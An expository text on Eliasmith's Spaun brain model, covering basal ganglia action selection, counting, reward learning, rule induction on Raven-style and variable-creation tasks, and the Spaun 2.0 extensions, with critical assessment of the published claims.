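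Neuroscientists still disagree about how the real basal ganglia select actions. *A biologically constrained spiking neural network model of the primate basal ganglia* (Girard, Lienard and colleagues, 2020) describes a circuit in which two of the main pathways overlap heavily, as they do in monkeys, whereas Spaun's circuit keeps them apart. Since both circuits can select actions, a model's success at doing so is weak evidence for its particular wiring.

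### Opening and closing routes

Spaun needs actions that do more than write a fixed vector into memory. *Biological cognition* shows why with a version of the alphabet model whose memory is permanently connected to its eye. If the eye sees a B, the image keeps pushing the memory back to B, so the model never gets to C.

A gate on the connection solves this by multiplying the visual signal by a value from the thalamus. Zero blocks the signal, and any other value lets it through. The modeller can then add a "look" action that opens the gate only after Z. This one rule covers every letter because it copies whatever the eye sees instead of naming a particular vector.

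A gate can also transform a vector as it passes through. Circular convolution consists of a fixed transformation followed by multiplication, so the same kind of circuit can unbind an item while routing it. Spaun uses this to answer questions. Its rules send either a position vector or a digit vector to the memory, and that choice determines what the memory returns.

Opening a route takes longer than writing a fixed vector. Stewart and his co-authors measured the time from one action to the next:

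| Type of step | Time |
|---|---|
| Simple action | 34 to 44 ms |
| Action that routes a vector between areas | 59 to 73 ms |
| Usual assumption in cognitive models | 50 ms |

These times follow from the time constants of the synapses and were not tuned by the group. The ranges reflect the spread in measured time constants for GABA. *Biological cognition* suggests that the usual 50 milliseconds, which psychologists inferred from behaviour, is an average over simple and complex steps. That is plausible, but it is an explanation after the fact until someone shows that tasks with only simple steps run faster. Spaun's cycle is probably longer than the earlier model's, because most of its AMPA synapses have a time constant of 10 milliseconds rather than 2.

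### What the task code changes

Every action in Spaun is an if-then rule that the designers wrote. Each rule has the general form "if one area matches vector a and another matches vector b, send vector c to a third area and route the contents of a fourth area to a fifth." In Nengo's current software, a designer writes each rule as one line of code stating its utility and effect, and Nengo turns that line into connection weights.

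For image recognition, Stewart and colleagues list four rules in their conference paper on Spaun:

- If the eye sees an A, put a placeholder in the task memory.
- If the task memory contains the placeholder, route the visual input there.
- If the eye sees an opening bracket, open the route from the encoding system to working memory.
- If the eye sees a question mark and the task memory contains 1, route working memory to the motor system.

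If the code is A3, the A triggers the first rule, and the second rule copies the 3 into the task memory. This overwrites the placeholder, so the second rule no longer applies and later digits go to working memory instead. Only the contents of the task memory have changed to cause this, and the connection weights stay the same.

The effect shows when the question mark appears. If a rule's score is the average of how well its conditions match, the relevant rules compare as follows:

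| Rule | Score with task memory at 1 | Score with task memory at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Question mark and task 1: draw the digit | 1 | 0.5 |
| Question mark and task 3: recall the list | 0.5 | 1 |
| Opening bracket: start storing | 0 | 0 |

The task code thus changes which rules can be selected. The first rule depends only on what Spaun sees, so a new A interrupts whatever Spaun is doing. This would explain why Spaun carried out only the last task when it was shown four task codes in a row.

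The basal ganglia control the order of Spaun's operations, which depends on the input and on the contents of memory. For this reason, Eliasmith and his co-authors write that the model's functional states are "not hardwired". But the rules that produce the order are part of the wiring. For example, the code A8 would put an 8 in the task memory of the 2012 model, but no rule would respond to it.

*Biological cognition* suggests two ways around this limit. Gates could load a rule from memory for temporary use, or the brain could learn to interpret instructions and store only frequent actions in the basal ganglia. The first Spaun does neither, but Choo's Spaun 2.0 can follow general instructions.

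### Counting from 3 to 5

Counting depends most on this loop, because Spaun has to choose several actions in a row while the input stays the same. To make Spaun count two steps from 3, the input is A4 [3] [2] followed by a question mark. The A4 puts a 4 in the task memory. The rules then send the 3 to one working memory and the 2 to another, and a third memory stores the number of steps taken.

| Moment | Current number | Steps required | Steps taken | Next action |
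|---|---|---|---|---|
| After [3] | THREE | empty | empty | Wait for the next digit |
| After [2] | THREE | TWO | empty | Wait for the question mark |
| Question mark | THREE | TWO | ZERO | Count |
| After one count | FOUR | TWO | ONE | Count |
| After two counts | FIVE | TWO | TWO | Draw the answer |

To count, the network binds the current number and the count of steps taken each to ADDONE, the vector that turns a number into the next. It stops when the steps taken match the steps requested. The vectors for different numbers are almost unrelated, so the dot product of these two counts stays near 0 until they match, then jumps to about 1. The rules then route the answer, FIVE, to the motor system, and the arm draws a 5.

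The first of these memories consists of the same neurons that hold the list in serial recall. Stewart and colleagues report accurate answers for any single-digit addition.

Each count takes Spaun 419 ± 10 milliseconds. A 1962 study found that people counting silently take 344 ± 135 milliseconds per count. Spaun is about a fifth slower than the human average but within the human range, which is wide (209 to 479 milliseconds). Its timing also varies far less than people's, which Eliasmith and his co-authors attribute to the model's relative simplicity.

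Spaun's designers set no parameter to match this result, since the timing follows from four measured synaptic time constants "plus the network architecture". The match is encouraging, but the time constants alone do not predict it, because the designers had choices in the architecture. At the pace of the earlier timing model, 419 milliseconds is enough for about six or seven routing actions. If the designers had written the rules with one more action per count, Spaun would have been about 60 milliseconds slower.

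Response times also vary more when Spaun counts further, as they do in people. The group links this to Weber's law and suspects that small irregularities accumulate like a random walk. But under the usual form of Weber's law, the standard deviation grows in proportion to the average, so counting four times as far should quadruple it, while a random walk would only double it. The group tested five simulated individuals, each at five count lengths, which is too few to tell the two patterns apart.

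### Learning which choice pays

In the reinforcement learning task, the best choice changes, so the designers could not write the utilities in advance and Spaun has to learn them. Stewart, Bekolay and Eliasmith first built the learning mechanism as a separate model, which they describe in *Learning to select actions with spiking neurons in the basal ganglia* (2012).

For each action a in state s, the model keeps an expected value, Q(s, a). After the action it compares the reward r with this expectation:

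e = r − Q(s, a)

The difference e is the prediction error. Suppose the expected value of an option is 0.4 and each trial changes that value by a tenth of the error. A reward of 1 gives an error of 0.6 and raises the value to 0.46, while no reward gives an error of −0.4 and lowers it to 0.36. If the option is rewarded on 72% of trials, the increases and decreases balance on average when the value is 0.72.

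In Spaun, the reward evaluation subsystem recognises the 1 that follows a rewarded guess and signals the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, which calculates the error. The error then determines how much dopamine reaches the synapses between the cortex and the neurons that score the action. These synapses change according to

Δωᵢⱼ = κ αⱼ aᵢ e

where aᵢ is the activity of the cortical neuron, αⱼ the gain of the striatal neuron and κ the speed of learning. This is a special case of MacNeil and Eliasmith's error-driven rule. The weights it changes do the same job as the ones that the designers calculated for the other tasks, since both sets turn the current state into a utility. The rule can start from small random weights.

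Nobody knows where suitable error signals would come from for error-driven learning elsewhere in Spaun. For learning from reward, there is good evidence of such a signal, because the firing of dopamine neurons in animals reflects how far a reward exceeds or falls short of expectations. The details of the model are more speculative. Stewart and his co-authors acknowledge that placing the calculation of this difference in the ventral striatum is controversial. Their model also sends a separate dopamine signal to each action, whereas most researchers assume a single signal for all actions. In support, they cite a finding that brief dopamine changes differ between regions of the striatum, but this does not show that the brain has a separate signal for every action.

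### The three-armed bandit

The task takes its name from slot machines, or one-armed bandits. The chances of a reward change every 20 trials:

| Trials | Choice 0 | Choice 1 | Choice 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| 21 to 40 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 41 to 60 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.12 |

Spaun gets no signal when the odds change, so it has to learn this from missing rewards. Over the 60 trials, its choices shift towards the best option in each block. A player who always chose the best option would win about 43 times, and one who guessed at random would win about 19.

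The supplement to the *Science* paper shows this in a graph of one run and does not report a total score. Each point on the graph is an average over five trials, so one choice changes it by 20 percentage points. The run shows that the learning mechanism works inside Spaun, but not how quickly or reliably it works.

### The comparison with rats

The separate model has been tested more thoroughly, against data that Kim and colleagues published in 2009. In their experiment, rats ran through a small maze and turned left or right for a chance of water, with the odds changing every 40 trials. Stewart and his co-authors simulated 200 rats over 160 trials. The simulated rats learned to prefer the better side and to switch when the odds changed.

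The proportion of left turns in the closest simulated run had a root-mean-square difference of 0.182 from one rat's record. This is a generous test, because the best of many runs will resemble a given rat partly by chance. But the group took the learning rate from earlier work and did not adjust it to fit the rats' data.

Stewart and his co-authors also compared the model's spikes in the ventral striatum with those of rats. For most of a trial, the spike counts do not differ significantly, and the 95% confidence limit on the difference is two spikes. Near the end of the reward period, they differ by between one and five spikes. The group suggests that adding a sense of timing might reduce this gap, since real dopamine neurons respond to when a reward arrives and the model's do not. They scaled the model's firing rates to match the rats' maximum, so only the shape of the activity over time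 counts as evidence.

The rats had two options instead of Spaun's three, although the supplement says they performed "this same task." The spikes in the comparison also came from the smaller model. The result supports the learning mechanism but does not directly test Spaun.

### Whether learning disturbs the other tasks

Artificial neural networks often lose old abilities when they learn new ones, because both use the same weights. The *Science* paper says that learning in the bandit task does not harm Spaun's performance on the other tasks, and that smaller models could not show this because they have no other tasks to disturb. The paper claims only that Spaun "minimally demonstrates" learning in a complex brain that is already running.

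The paper gives no scores for the other seven tasks before and after learning. The claim that learning does not harm them is still credible, because learning changes only the weights that set the utilities of the three choices. The learned utilities could disrupt another task only if one of those choices began to win during it, which is unlikely because the task memory would hold a different number.

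The separate model used the same weights to learn two tasks. Stewart and his co-authors trained it for 40 trials in an environment where turning right was rewarded 72% of the time and turning left 12%, then for 40 trials in a second environment with those probabilities reversed. With learning then switched off, the model chose well in the second environment but was only slightly above chance in the first. It was considerably more accurate when they alternated the environments every 10 trials, with the same total amount of training.

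So the mechanism does not prevent forgetting. Spaun avoids it mainly because the weights for its only learned task are separate from everything else. A harder test would give Spaun two reward tasks with the same three choices, one after the other, and then return to the first.

### Learning over longer sequences

The bandit task gives its reward immediately after each choice. Many real tasks require several steps before a reward, and the 2012 rule fails on them. In a maze with two turns and a reward of 1 after the second, the first turn never brings a reward itself, so its value stays at zero even if it is the only way to the goal.

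The standard solution, temporal-difference learning, adds the value of the next step to the error:

e = r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and γ reduces the value of rewards that are further away. If γ is 0.9 and the second turn already has a value of 1, the first turn gets an error of 0.9 and its value begins to rise. Computing this error is hard in a brain model that runs continuously, because the network has to compare values from two different moments.

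In *A neural reinforcement learning model for tasks with unknown time delays*, Rasmussen and Eliasmith present a model that learns sequences of unrewarded actions, even when the delays between actions, their effects and rewards are unknown and vary. They describe it as the first neural model that can learn under these conditions.

*A neural model of hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Rasmussen, Voelker and Eliasmith, 2017) adds several levels of action. A high-level choice, such as going to the kitchen, guides the smaller choices that carry it out. Computer scientists had already found advantages in this method. But according to the thesis *Hierarchical reinforcement learning in a biologically plausible neural architecture*, nobody had implemented it in a neural model, so it was unclear whether it was relevant to brains.

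The group has found it harder to model improvement with practice. *Up and Down the Ladder of Abstraction*, a set of lecture notes on the group's modelling methods, reports that the models improve with practice only on basic mappings from input to output. Combining movements into practised sequences still needs research. The notes also say that the counting task alone takes a lot of code.

Neither of Rasmussen's models is among Choo's extensions to Spaun 2.0.

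## How Spaun infers a rule from examples

For counting and list recall, the designers knew the rule and wrote it into the basal ganglia. In fluid reasoning (A7) and rapid variable creation (A6), the rule changes from one problem to the next, so Spaun has to infer it from a few examples and apply it to a new case, which psychologists call induction. For example, given 1 2 3, then 5 6 7, then 3 4 and a gap, Spaun should draw a 5. It uses the same method for both tasks, with only the binding operation it already uses for lists.

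### A rule as a vector

If a rule turns vector A into vector B, the network can represent the rule as a third vector, T, for which A ⊛ T = B. Binding both sides with the inverse of A leaves

T ≈ A⁺ ⊛ B

One pair gives a rule that may fit only that pair. With n pairs, the network takes the average:

T = (1/n) Σ Aᵢ⁺ ⊛ Bᵢ

To complete the pattern, it binds T with the last item before the gap.

Rasmussen and Eliasmith (2011) built the first spiking version of this method in *A Neural Model of Rule Generation in Inductive Reasoning* and credited the formula to a 2001 thesis by Neumann. For unitary vectors, the average is the least-squares solution. Binding with a unitary vector preserves length, so the error in predicting B, A ⊛ T − B, has the same length as T − A⁺ ⊛ B. The sum of these squared lengths over all the examples is smallest when T is the average of the A⁺ ⊛ B vectors.

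The pattern 1 2 3; 5 6 7; 3 4 ? is easy to work through by hand with simple vectors. Each digit is a vector of ten elements, numbered 0 to 9, with a 1 at the digit's own position and 0 everywhere else, so ONE is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Binding two such vectors adds the positions of their 1s, wrapping round at ten, so binding with a vector whose 1 is at position k shifts the other vector by k places. Inverting a vector moves its 1 from position p to position 10 − p.

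| Pair | Position in the inverse of the first digit | Position in the second digit | Sum | Position in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 9 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 → 3 | 8 | 3 | 11 | 1 |
| 5 → 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 | 1 |
| 6 → 7 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 1 |

All four pairs give the same vector, so their average, T, also has its 1 at position 1. Binding a vector with T shifts it by one position, so binding FOUR with T moves the 1 from position 4 to position 5, which is FIVE.

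When the examples imply different shifts, the average gives the most weight to the most common one. If the second row were 5 6 8, three pairs would give a shift of one and the last pair a shift of two. Binding this T with FOUR would give 0.75 × FIVE + 0.25 × SIX, and a clean-up memory would return FIVE.

The method compares only neighbouring items, so it misses rules that involve more than two. In 1 2 3; 2 3 5; 4 1 ?, for example, the third number is the sum of the first two, so the right answer is 5. But three of the four neighbouring pairs in the examples go up by one and the last goes up by two, so the method's best answer is 2.

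### What changes with Spaun's own vectors

With Spaun's own number vectors, every step from one number to the next gives the same vector, ADDONE, so for single digits the calculation with ideal vectors is as exact as the one above. The neurons add errors, but averaging four pairs halves their typical size if the errors are independent from pair to pair.

Longer items also create interference within the calculation. One of the A7 patterns is 5, 55, 555; 2, 22, 222; 1, 11, ?, and the right answer is 111. Spaun stores each item as a list, so 5 is P1 ⊛ FIVE and 55 is P1 ⊛ FIVE + P2 ⊛ FIVE. In the step from 5 to 55, the FIVE cancels out and leaves

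I + POS

Here POS is the vector that leads from one list position to the next, and I is the identity vector, a 1 followed by zeros, which leaves any vector unchanged. This rule means "keep what is there and add a copy one place further on". The step from 55 to 555 gives a less tidy result:

POS⁺ + 2I + 2POS + POS ⊛ POS

The row of 2s gives the same two vectors, because the 2 cancels out as well. If the network binds their average with the list 11 and scales the result to length 1, the digit 1 gets these scores:

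| Position in the answer | Score of the digit 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.12 |

The digits in the answer become much weaker after the third, but they don't stop there. A clean-up memory with a cut-off of 0.3, the value in Choo's earlier list model, would keep three 1s and reject the fourth. This calculation assumes that every digit in a list is equally strong, which is only roughly true of Spaun.

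### Holding the rule without changing any weights

A network of neurons cannot wait for all the examples and then add them up, so it updates T after each pair:

Tᵢ₊₁ = Tᵢ − wᵢ (Tᵢ − Aᵢ⁺ ⊛ Bᵢ)

The term in brackets is the difference between the current rule and the one inferred from the latest pair. If w is 1 for the first pair and 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 for the next three, the result is the plain average. If w stays at 0.5, the latest of four pairs counts eight times as much as the earliest.

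Two working memories hold the items of a pair, and the transformation calculation subsystem compares them and stores a running average of the results. The rule exists only as neural activity, like a stored list, and no connection weights change. Eliasmith and his co-authors still count this as learning, because earlier input changes later behaviour, and describe it as short-term adaptation. The rule is lost when the activity fades, so Spaun does not improve at a type of problem with practice.

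Spaun can answer early because T is available after the first pair. When the group asked for an answer halfway through the second row, Spaun guessed correctly.

A6 and A7 both use the subsystem, so A7 needs few neurons of its own. Eliasmith and his co-authors report that removing A7 would save only 900 neurons, all in the basal ganglia and thalamus. These neurons detect the task and route information between parts the model already has.

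### Raven's matrices and Spaun's version

In Raven's Progressive Matrices, a person sees a three-by-three grid with a figure in every cell except the last, and chooses the missing figure from eight options. In an example from Rasmussen and Eliasmith, the number of triangles rises by one along each row, the triangles always point the same way, and each row has one circle, one square and one diamond in the background. A person has to notice all three rules and combine them. The Advanced version of the test, which has 36 matrices, distinguishes between people of average and above-average ability.

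Eliasmith and his co-authors call Spaun's digit version "isomorphic to the induction problems" in Raven's test, meaning that it has the same structure. That is a fair description of the rule Spaun has to find, but the digit version leaves out much of the original's difficulty. In Raven's test, a person must first decide which features of a drawing matter and which figures in neighbouring cells correspond. Spaun's version is harder in one respect, because Spaun has to draw the answer itself and cannot check it against a list of options.

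### How good is the score?

Spaun drew the correct answer in 75% of 40 runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 88%. In the *Science* paper, Eliasmith and his co-authors instead give a "match-adjusted" rate of 88% and set it beside a human average of 89%. They made the adjustment because people can guess among eight options and Spaun cannot. They assume that whenever Spaun was wrong, it would have narrowed the options to two and picked the right one half the time:

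75% + 25% × 0.5 = 87.5%

The result depends heavily on this assumption:

| Assumption about Spaun's wrong answers | Score | After adjusting the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No credit | 75% | 60% to 88% |
| Blind guess among eight options | 78% | 65% to 90% |
| Blind guess between two options | 88% | 80% to 94% |

The group gives no evidence that Spaun's errors leave just two plausible options. A direct test was possible, because Rasmussen and Eliasmith had already built a network that compares the vector it generates with the vectors for all eight options and picks the closest. If Spaun's wrong drawings mostly came from vectors close to the right one, such a test could even have given a score above 88%. Without it, the measured result is the raw 75%.

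The human figure has limits too. It comes from a 1964 analysis and covers only the 5 matrices out of 36 that involve nothing but an induction rule, so it is not a score on the whole test. The people in that study also solved drawn matrices. Most adults would probably find 4 3 2; 8 7 6; 4 3 ? easier than those, and if so, the fair human benchmark for Spaun's task is above 89%. The evidence supports a more modest conclusion than near-equality with people: the model usually finds a simple rule that its designers had not written in. (What a Raven's score says about the intelligence of a machine is a separate question.)

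### Rapid variable creation

In 2009 the cognitive scientist Robert Hadley described a task that people solve easily and argued that no neural network of the time could perform it as quickly. In his example, which Stewart and colleagues repeat, a listener learns that the right response to "biffle biffle rose zarple" is "rose zarple", and then hears two more examples with "frog" and "dog" in place of "rose". When people are then asked to respond to "biffle biffle quoggie zarple", they answer "quoggie zarple". The third word can be anything, so they appear to have created a variable, a slot that accepts any content, within seconds.

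Spaun's task A6 has the same form, with digits in place of words. In the example 3312 → 12, 3392 → 92, 3362 → 62, 3342 → ?, the 33 corresponds to "biffle biffle", the final 2 corresponds to "zarple", and the third digit varies.

The transformation method solves this without a variable. In each example, comparing a four-digit list with a two-digit list produces eight terms. The third digit of the long list becomes the first digit of the short one, and the fourth becomes the second. Both digits shift by two places, so the term for this shift is twice as strong as any other. The varying digit cancels out of this term because ONE⁺ ⊛ ONE, NINE⁺ ⊛ NINE and SIX⁺ ⊛ SIX all give the identity vector. Terms that depend on the varying digit differ between the three examples, so averaging reduces each to a third of its strength.

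Binding the average with 3342 and scaling the result to length 1 gives these scores, again for ideal vectors of equal strength:

| Position in the answer | Best match | Score | Next best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2 and 3 (tie) | 0.19 | 0.05 |

A cut-off of 0.3 gives the correct answer, 4 2. But the 4 only just passes, and a little noise could turn it into a dash. The fixed 2 is much safer because several terms support it. By this calculation, Spaun should make most of its errors on the varying digit, which makes the task interesting. The group shows two successful runs but reports no success rate, so its results can't confirm this.

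### Does Spaun meet Hadley's challenge?

Eliasmith and his co-authors take two seconds as the human standard and report that Spaun answers after 150 milliseconds of simulated time. Stewart and colleagues give about two seconds for the earlier version. Neither figure can include the time taken to present all the examples, since at Spaun's usual pace the characters from the first bracket to the question mark take about 11 seconds. By the question mark, the network has already computed T and only has to bind it with the new list. Spaun is certainly fast enough to meet the human standard, but it is too fast to be a realistic model of human timing, because people need longer than 150 milliseconds just to press a button when a light comes on.

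Hadley (2001) argues in *Very Rapid Induction of General Patterns* that synapses need hours or days to change in a useful way, so people who find a new pattern within seconds must be combining skills they already have rather than training a network to do it. His premise is open to doubt, since later models of memory, including one from Eliasmith's laboratory, rely on rapid and temporary changes in synapses. But Spaun is consistent with his conclusion, because it finds the pattern with its weights fixed.

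In the same paper, Hadley sets a stricter challenge. A single network without separate modules or classical symbols should solve the task as a side effect of earlier training that included no task with the same underlying structure. Spaun doesn't meet these conditions. It consists of many modules, and its designers trained only its visual system and gave it both a part for computing transformations and a set of rules for this particular task.

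Hadley excludes modular networks because much of their power comes from passing data between modules, as in traditional AI programs, but he considers them a promising account of how people infer rules. He argues that the brain must be able to send information between its skill modules in new combinations, and that this requires a classical architecture of some kind. Spaun's basal ganglia send information between modules, but only in combinations that the designers specified. So Spaun fits Hadley's account of the mind quite well, but does little to defend the networks he was criticising.

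The test items also differ, because "quoggie" is a new word, whereas Spaun already has a number vector, a clean-up entry and a pen command for the digit 4. The vector T would shift an unfamiliar vector just as well, but Spaun would have no clean-up entry or pen command for the result. Hadley points out that nonsense words are less new than they seem, because they consist of familiar sounds and letters. A person can pronounce "quoggie" by combining those sounds. Spaun cannot do anything similar, because it treats each digit as a whole.

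Eliasmith and his co-authors call Spaun the first neural architecture to solve rapid variable creation, which is a reasonable claim for patterns built from a known vocabulary. Requiring a network to respond correctly to a character it had never seen would better test what Hadley had in mind.

### Fuller models of Raven's test

Spaun uses a simplified form of the 2011 model by Rasmussen and Eliasmith, which works on Raven's actual matrices. That model has about 42,000 neurons and describes each cell as a sum of features bound to values, such as

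SHAPE ⊛ CIRCLE + NUMBER ⊛ THREE + SHADING ⊛ SOLID

The model goes through neighbouring cells row by row, as people's eyes tend to do. In one matrix, the rows contain one, two and three circles, then one, two and three squares, then one and two triangles and a gap. Each pair of cells suggests a rule about a particular shape, but only "one more object" is common to all of them, so averaging the rules strengthens this part and weakens the rest. The model correctly chose three triangles. To test how general the rule was, Rasmussen and Eliasmith then bound it with the vector for four squares. Among the eight options, the result was closest to five squares, although neither four nor five squares had appeared in the examples.

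The 2011 model addresses a problem that Earl Hunt raised in 1973. Psychologists use the matrices to measure fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems. But if people solve them by choosing from rules they already know, the test measures stored knowledge, or crystallised intelligence. An influential 1990 program by Carpenter, Just and Shell reproduced human error rates, but its programmers had supplied all the rules. The 2011 model generates rules from the matrix. It adds unfamiliar rules to a clean-up memory and uses new versions of familiar ones to refine those already stored. A library of rules could plausibly grow from experience this way, and the stored rules make the model faster and more confident on later matrices that need them.

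The model's performance also varies in ways that people's does. When Rasmussen and Eliasmith ran the same model repeatedly, it solved different matrices each time, but its average score stayed stable. Its accuracy rose when its vectors had more dimensions, which requires more neurons, and when it used a stricter standard for accepting a rule. They compare the first effect to differences in brain structure between people, and the second to differences in strategy.

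However, the researchers translated the images into vectors for the model, and an ordinary program, rather than neurons, fed in the matrix cells, checked whether a rule was good enough and selected an answer when there were several rules. Spaun uses neurons to read its input and control its own steps, but it solves simpler problems. Neither model uses spiking neurons for the whole process of solving a Raven's matrix, from the drawings to the answer.

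Rasmussen and Eliasmith (2014) later published a longer study of a spiking model for the Advanced test. The study also covers how performance declines with age. Spiking models suit this topic because a modeller can remove neurons or make them noisier and measure how the test score changes.

### Vector solvers and language models

Other researchers have since combined similar vectors with modern image recognition. They mostly work with RAVEN, a large collection of computer-generated matrices, and I-RAVEN, a corrected version. RAVEN needed correcting because a program could often find the right answer by comparing the eight answer options and ignoring the matrix. Spaun could not have used this shortcut because it is given no answer options.

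A 2023 system trains a neural network to describe the panels as vectors and then reasons about them with vector operations, so it doesn't have to search exhaustively through possible rules. It answered 87.7% of the RAVEN matrices and 88.1% of the I-RAVEN matrices correctly, a record at the time. The similarity to Spaun's adjusted 88% is a coincidence, because the problems are entirely different.

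A Zurich team has compared this approach with large language models. To test reasoning separately from vision, the team described the figures to the models in text. Even so, neither GPT-4 nor Llama-3 70B got a perfect score on the simplest I-RAVEN layout, which has one figure in each panel. The team traced the errors mainly to arithmetic rules, such as a third panel whose value is the sum of the other two. Both models are several generations old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones.

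Spaun's method would fail on the same rules, since it only compares neighbouring items. The Zurich team's own vector system avoids this by using a fixed template for rules and learning which vectors belong in each place. The template can relate the third panel to both of the others at once. The template also brings back a mild form of Hunt's problem, because the designers decide in advance which kinds of rule the system can discover. Spaun's designers made a similar decision when they assumed that one vector could link every item to the next.

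## Extending the model in Spaun 2.0, and what it costs to run

In 2012 Eliasmith and his co-authors predicted that only Spaun's basal ganglia would have to change to add a task that uses cortical parts the model already has. By their count, fluid reasoning added 900 neurons, about 0.04% of the model, while another working memory network would add about 200,000, or 8%. Spaun 2.0 is the best test of this prediction because it has both new tasks and new parts.

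### How easy it is to add a task

The 900 neurons are what a brain would need for the extra task, not a measure of the designer's work. In the supplement to the *Science* paper, Eliasmith and his co-authors write that they "do not mean to suggest that these changes will be simple", only that they know of no obstacle in principle.

Much of the work of adding a task comes from the competition between rules. The basal ganglia score every rule at every moment, whatever the task, so a new rule can win when it shouldn't. Suppose a rule's score is the average of how well its conditions match, and a designer adds a rule whose only condition is that the visual input is a question mark. The new rule would score 1 at the end of all the other tasks and tie with the rule that should win. Adding the task number as a second condition lowers its score there to 0.5. The designer has to check each new rule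 against all the existing ones in this way, so the work increases with each task.

The lecture notes *Up and Down the Ladder of Abstraction*, by a member of the laboratory, describe the result as an unmanageable amount of code. They report that Xuan Choo, who built Spaun 2.0, advises anyone whose task needs a new module to rebuild Spaun rather than edit it. The lecturer suggests a clearer notation for the rules, rules that need less fine-tuning, and faster hardware so that designers can test changes sooner. A higher-level design language would also help, but nobody yet knows how to describe systems of this size efficiently, because so few exist.

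Choo's advice is compatible with the 2012 prediction, which covers only tasks that reuse existing parts. But the advice shows how much that condition matters, because a designer whose task needs new parts may have to start again instead of just writing a few more rules.

### What Choo rebuilt

The original Spaun joined six existing cognitive models into one network. In his doctoral thesis, *Spaun 2.0* (May 2018), Choo identifies problems with that network, modifies it to fix them, and reorganises and reimplements the whole model before adding anything new. He finds the new version more accurate than the original at list memory and at both induction tasks (rapid variable creation and fluid reasoning).

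The original Spaun had room to improve on these tasks. Its confidence intervals missed 5 of the 22 human averages for list memory, and it solved 75% of its fluid reasoning problems. Some of the gain in Spaun 2.0 probably comes from size alone, since larger groups of neurons represent vectors with less noise.

The table combines Choo's account with the improvements that Eliasmith lists in his 2023 talk.

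| | Original Spaun | Spaun 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 2.5 million | 6.6 million (Choo) or 6.3 million (Eliasmith) |
| Tasks | 8 | 12 |
| Images | 28 by 28 pixels | Up to 256 by 256 pixels, in colour |
| Character recognition | 94% of unfamiliar digits | As accurate as people |
| List memory | Lists of four to seven digits compared with human data | Closer to human recall, for lists of any length |
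| Raven's patterns | Simple induction rules | More patterns, but not all |
| Arm | Fixed controller | Adapts to unknown forces |

Eliasmith adds that everything in the new model is spiking, whereas "a little piece of the motor system" in the original was not. Three of the original's four visual layers were not spiking either, so the change is larger than he suggests.

The laboratory also has a separate model that handles the full range of Raven's matrices, but Eliasmith says he did not integrate all of it into Spaun. Adding a finished model to Spaun therefore takes further work, even when the same laboratory built it with the same methods.

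The growth in Spaun's neuron count supports the 2012 distinction between new tasks and new parts. A task that needs new senses or new kinds of control requires far more neurons than one that needs a few new rules. In 2017 the laboratory had an updated version with almost 4 million neurons, which still performed eight tasks on 28-by-28-pixel images. If this was the rebuilt model before its extensions, the extensions and the four extra tasks added about 2.6 million neurons, or about 650,000 per extra task.

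### An arm that adapts and an eye for photographs

The original arm controller calculates torques for an arm whose properties are specified in advance. If someone hangs a weight on the arm, or a force pushes the hand sideways as it moves, those torques are wrong and the pen strays from its path. Choo gave Spaun 2.0 a motor system that adapts to unknown force fields, which are forces that vary with the arm's position or movement.

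An adaptive controller learns a correction and adds it to the usual command. For example, if an unfamiliar weight requires an extra 2 units of torque at the elbow, and the controller makes up half of the remaining shortfall on each reach, the correction is 1 after the first reach, 1.5 after the second and 1.75 after the third. Unlike most of Spaun, the arm has an obvious error signal, the gap between the intended and the actual movement.

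In a video that Eliasmith showed, the same adaptive controller drives a physical robot arm holding a weight it has never encountered. The controller runs on neuromorphic chips, which have circuits designed for spiking neurons. The arm's reaches improve markedly after a couple of attempts, and after 30 minutes of training it goes straight to the target. This is good evidence for the controller, but the demonstration did not use the rest of Spaun. The simulated arm now has three degrees of freedom, up from two in the conference paper by Stewart and colleagues, and moves by contracting muscles.

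The new visual system compresses colour images of 256 by 256 pixels. Each contains 196,608 values, about 250 times as many as the 784 in the original model's images. The system sorts the colour images into a thousand categories, so a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time, compared with 10% for digits. Eliasmith says that it is less accurate than the laboratory's best non-spiking network, but "very competitive".

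Eliasmith demonstrates it with a task in which Spaun sees two pictures and writes 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Two photographs of different dogs count as a match even though they may differ in almost every pixel, so Spaun has to compare the categories rather than the images. Spaun 2.0 can recognise a police car, but in all of his examples it still writes only digits.

### Following instructions

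When the first Spaun appeared, Eliasmith was already working on versions that could learn new tasks and understand more complex instructions, according to Popular Science's *Meet Spaun, The Most Complex Simulated Brain Ever*. *General Instruction Following in a Large-Scale Biologically Plausible Brain Model* (Choo and Eliasmith, 2013) describes a separate network of 318,870 spiking neurons that follows memorised commands, such as to press one button on seeing a 1 and another on seeing a 2.

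The commands are neural activity, and fixed connections to the basal ganglia and other areas detect when one applies and carry it out. This differs from the original Spaun, where a designer had to write each rule into the connections. The model takes 77 milliseconds longer to choose between two responses than to give a single known response. One routing action takes 59 to 73 milliseconds in the laboratory's earlier timing model, so one additional routing step could account for most of the delay.

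In Spaun 2.0, an M in the input signals that general instructions will follow. Each instruction specifies what the model should do if a particular input appears. The action can be a whole task or an arbitrary response, such as writing an 8 when a police car appears. Eliasmith can show the model a series of instructions, then tell it to follow only the second one or to move on to the next. An instruction can also use the result of an earlier step.

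The binding operation that Spaun uses for lists is enough to store such a series. One instruction could be the vector

R = IF ⊛ POLICECAR + THEN ⊛ EIGHT

and three of them could form the memory

M = P1 ⊛ R1 + P2 ⊛ R2 + P3 ⊛ R3

To follow the second instruction, the network would unbind M with P2, compare the IF part with what the eye sees, and unbind the THEN part to get the response. It would then bind P2 with POS to get the next position. With ideal vectors of length 1, the right response scores about 0.41, the same as a digit in a list of six, while a typical wrong one scores 0.04 with 512 dimensions. Interference is therefore a minor problem for a short series. Control is harder, because the basal ganglia need general rules for reading an instruction, carrying it out and returning for the next.

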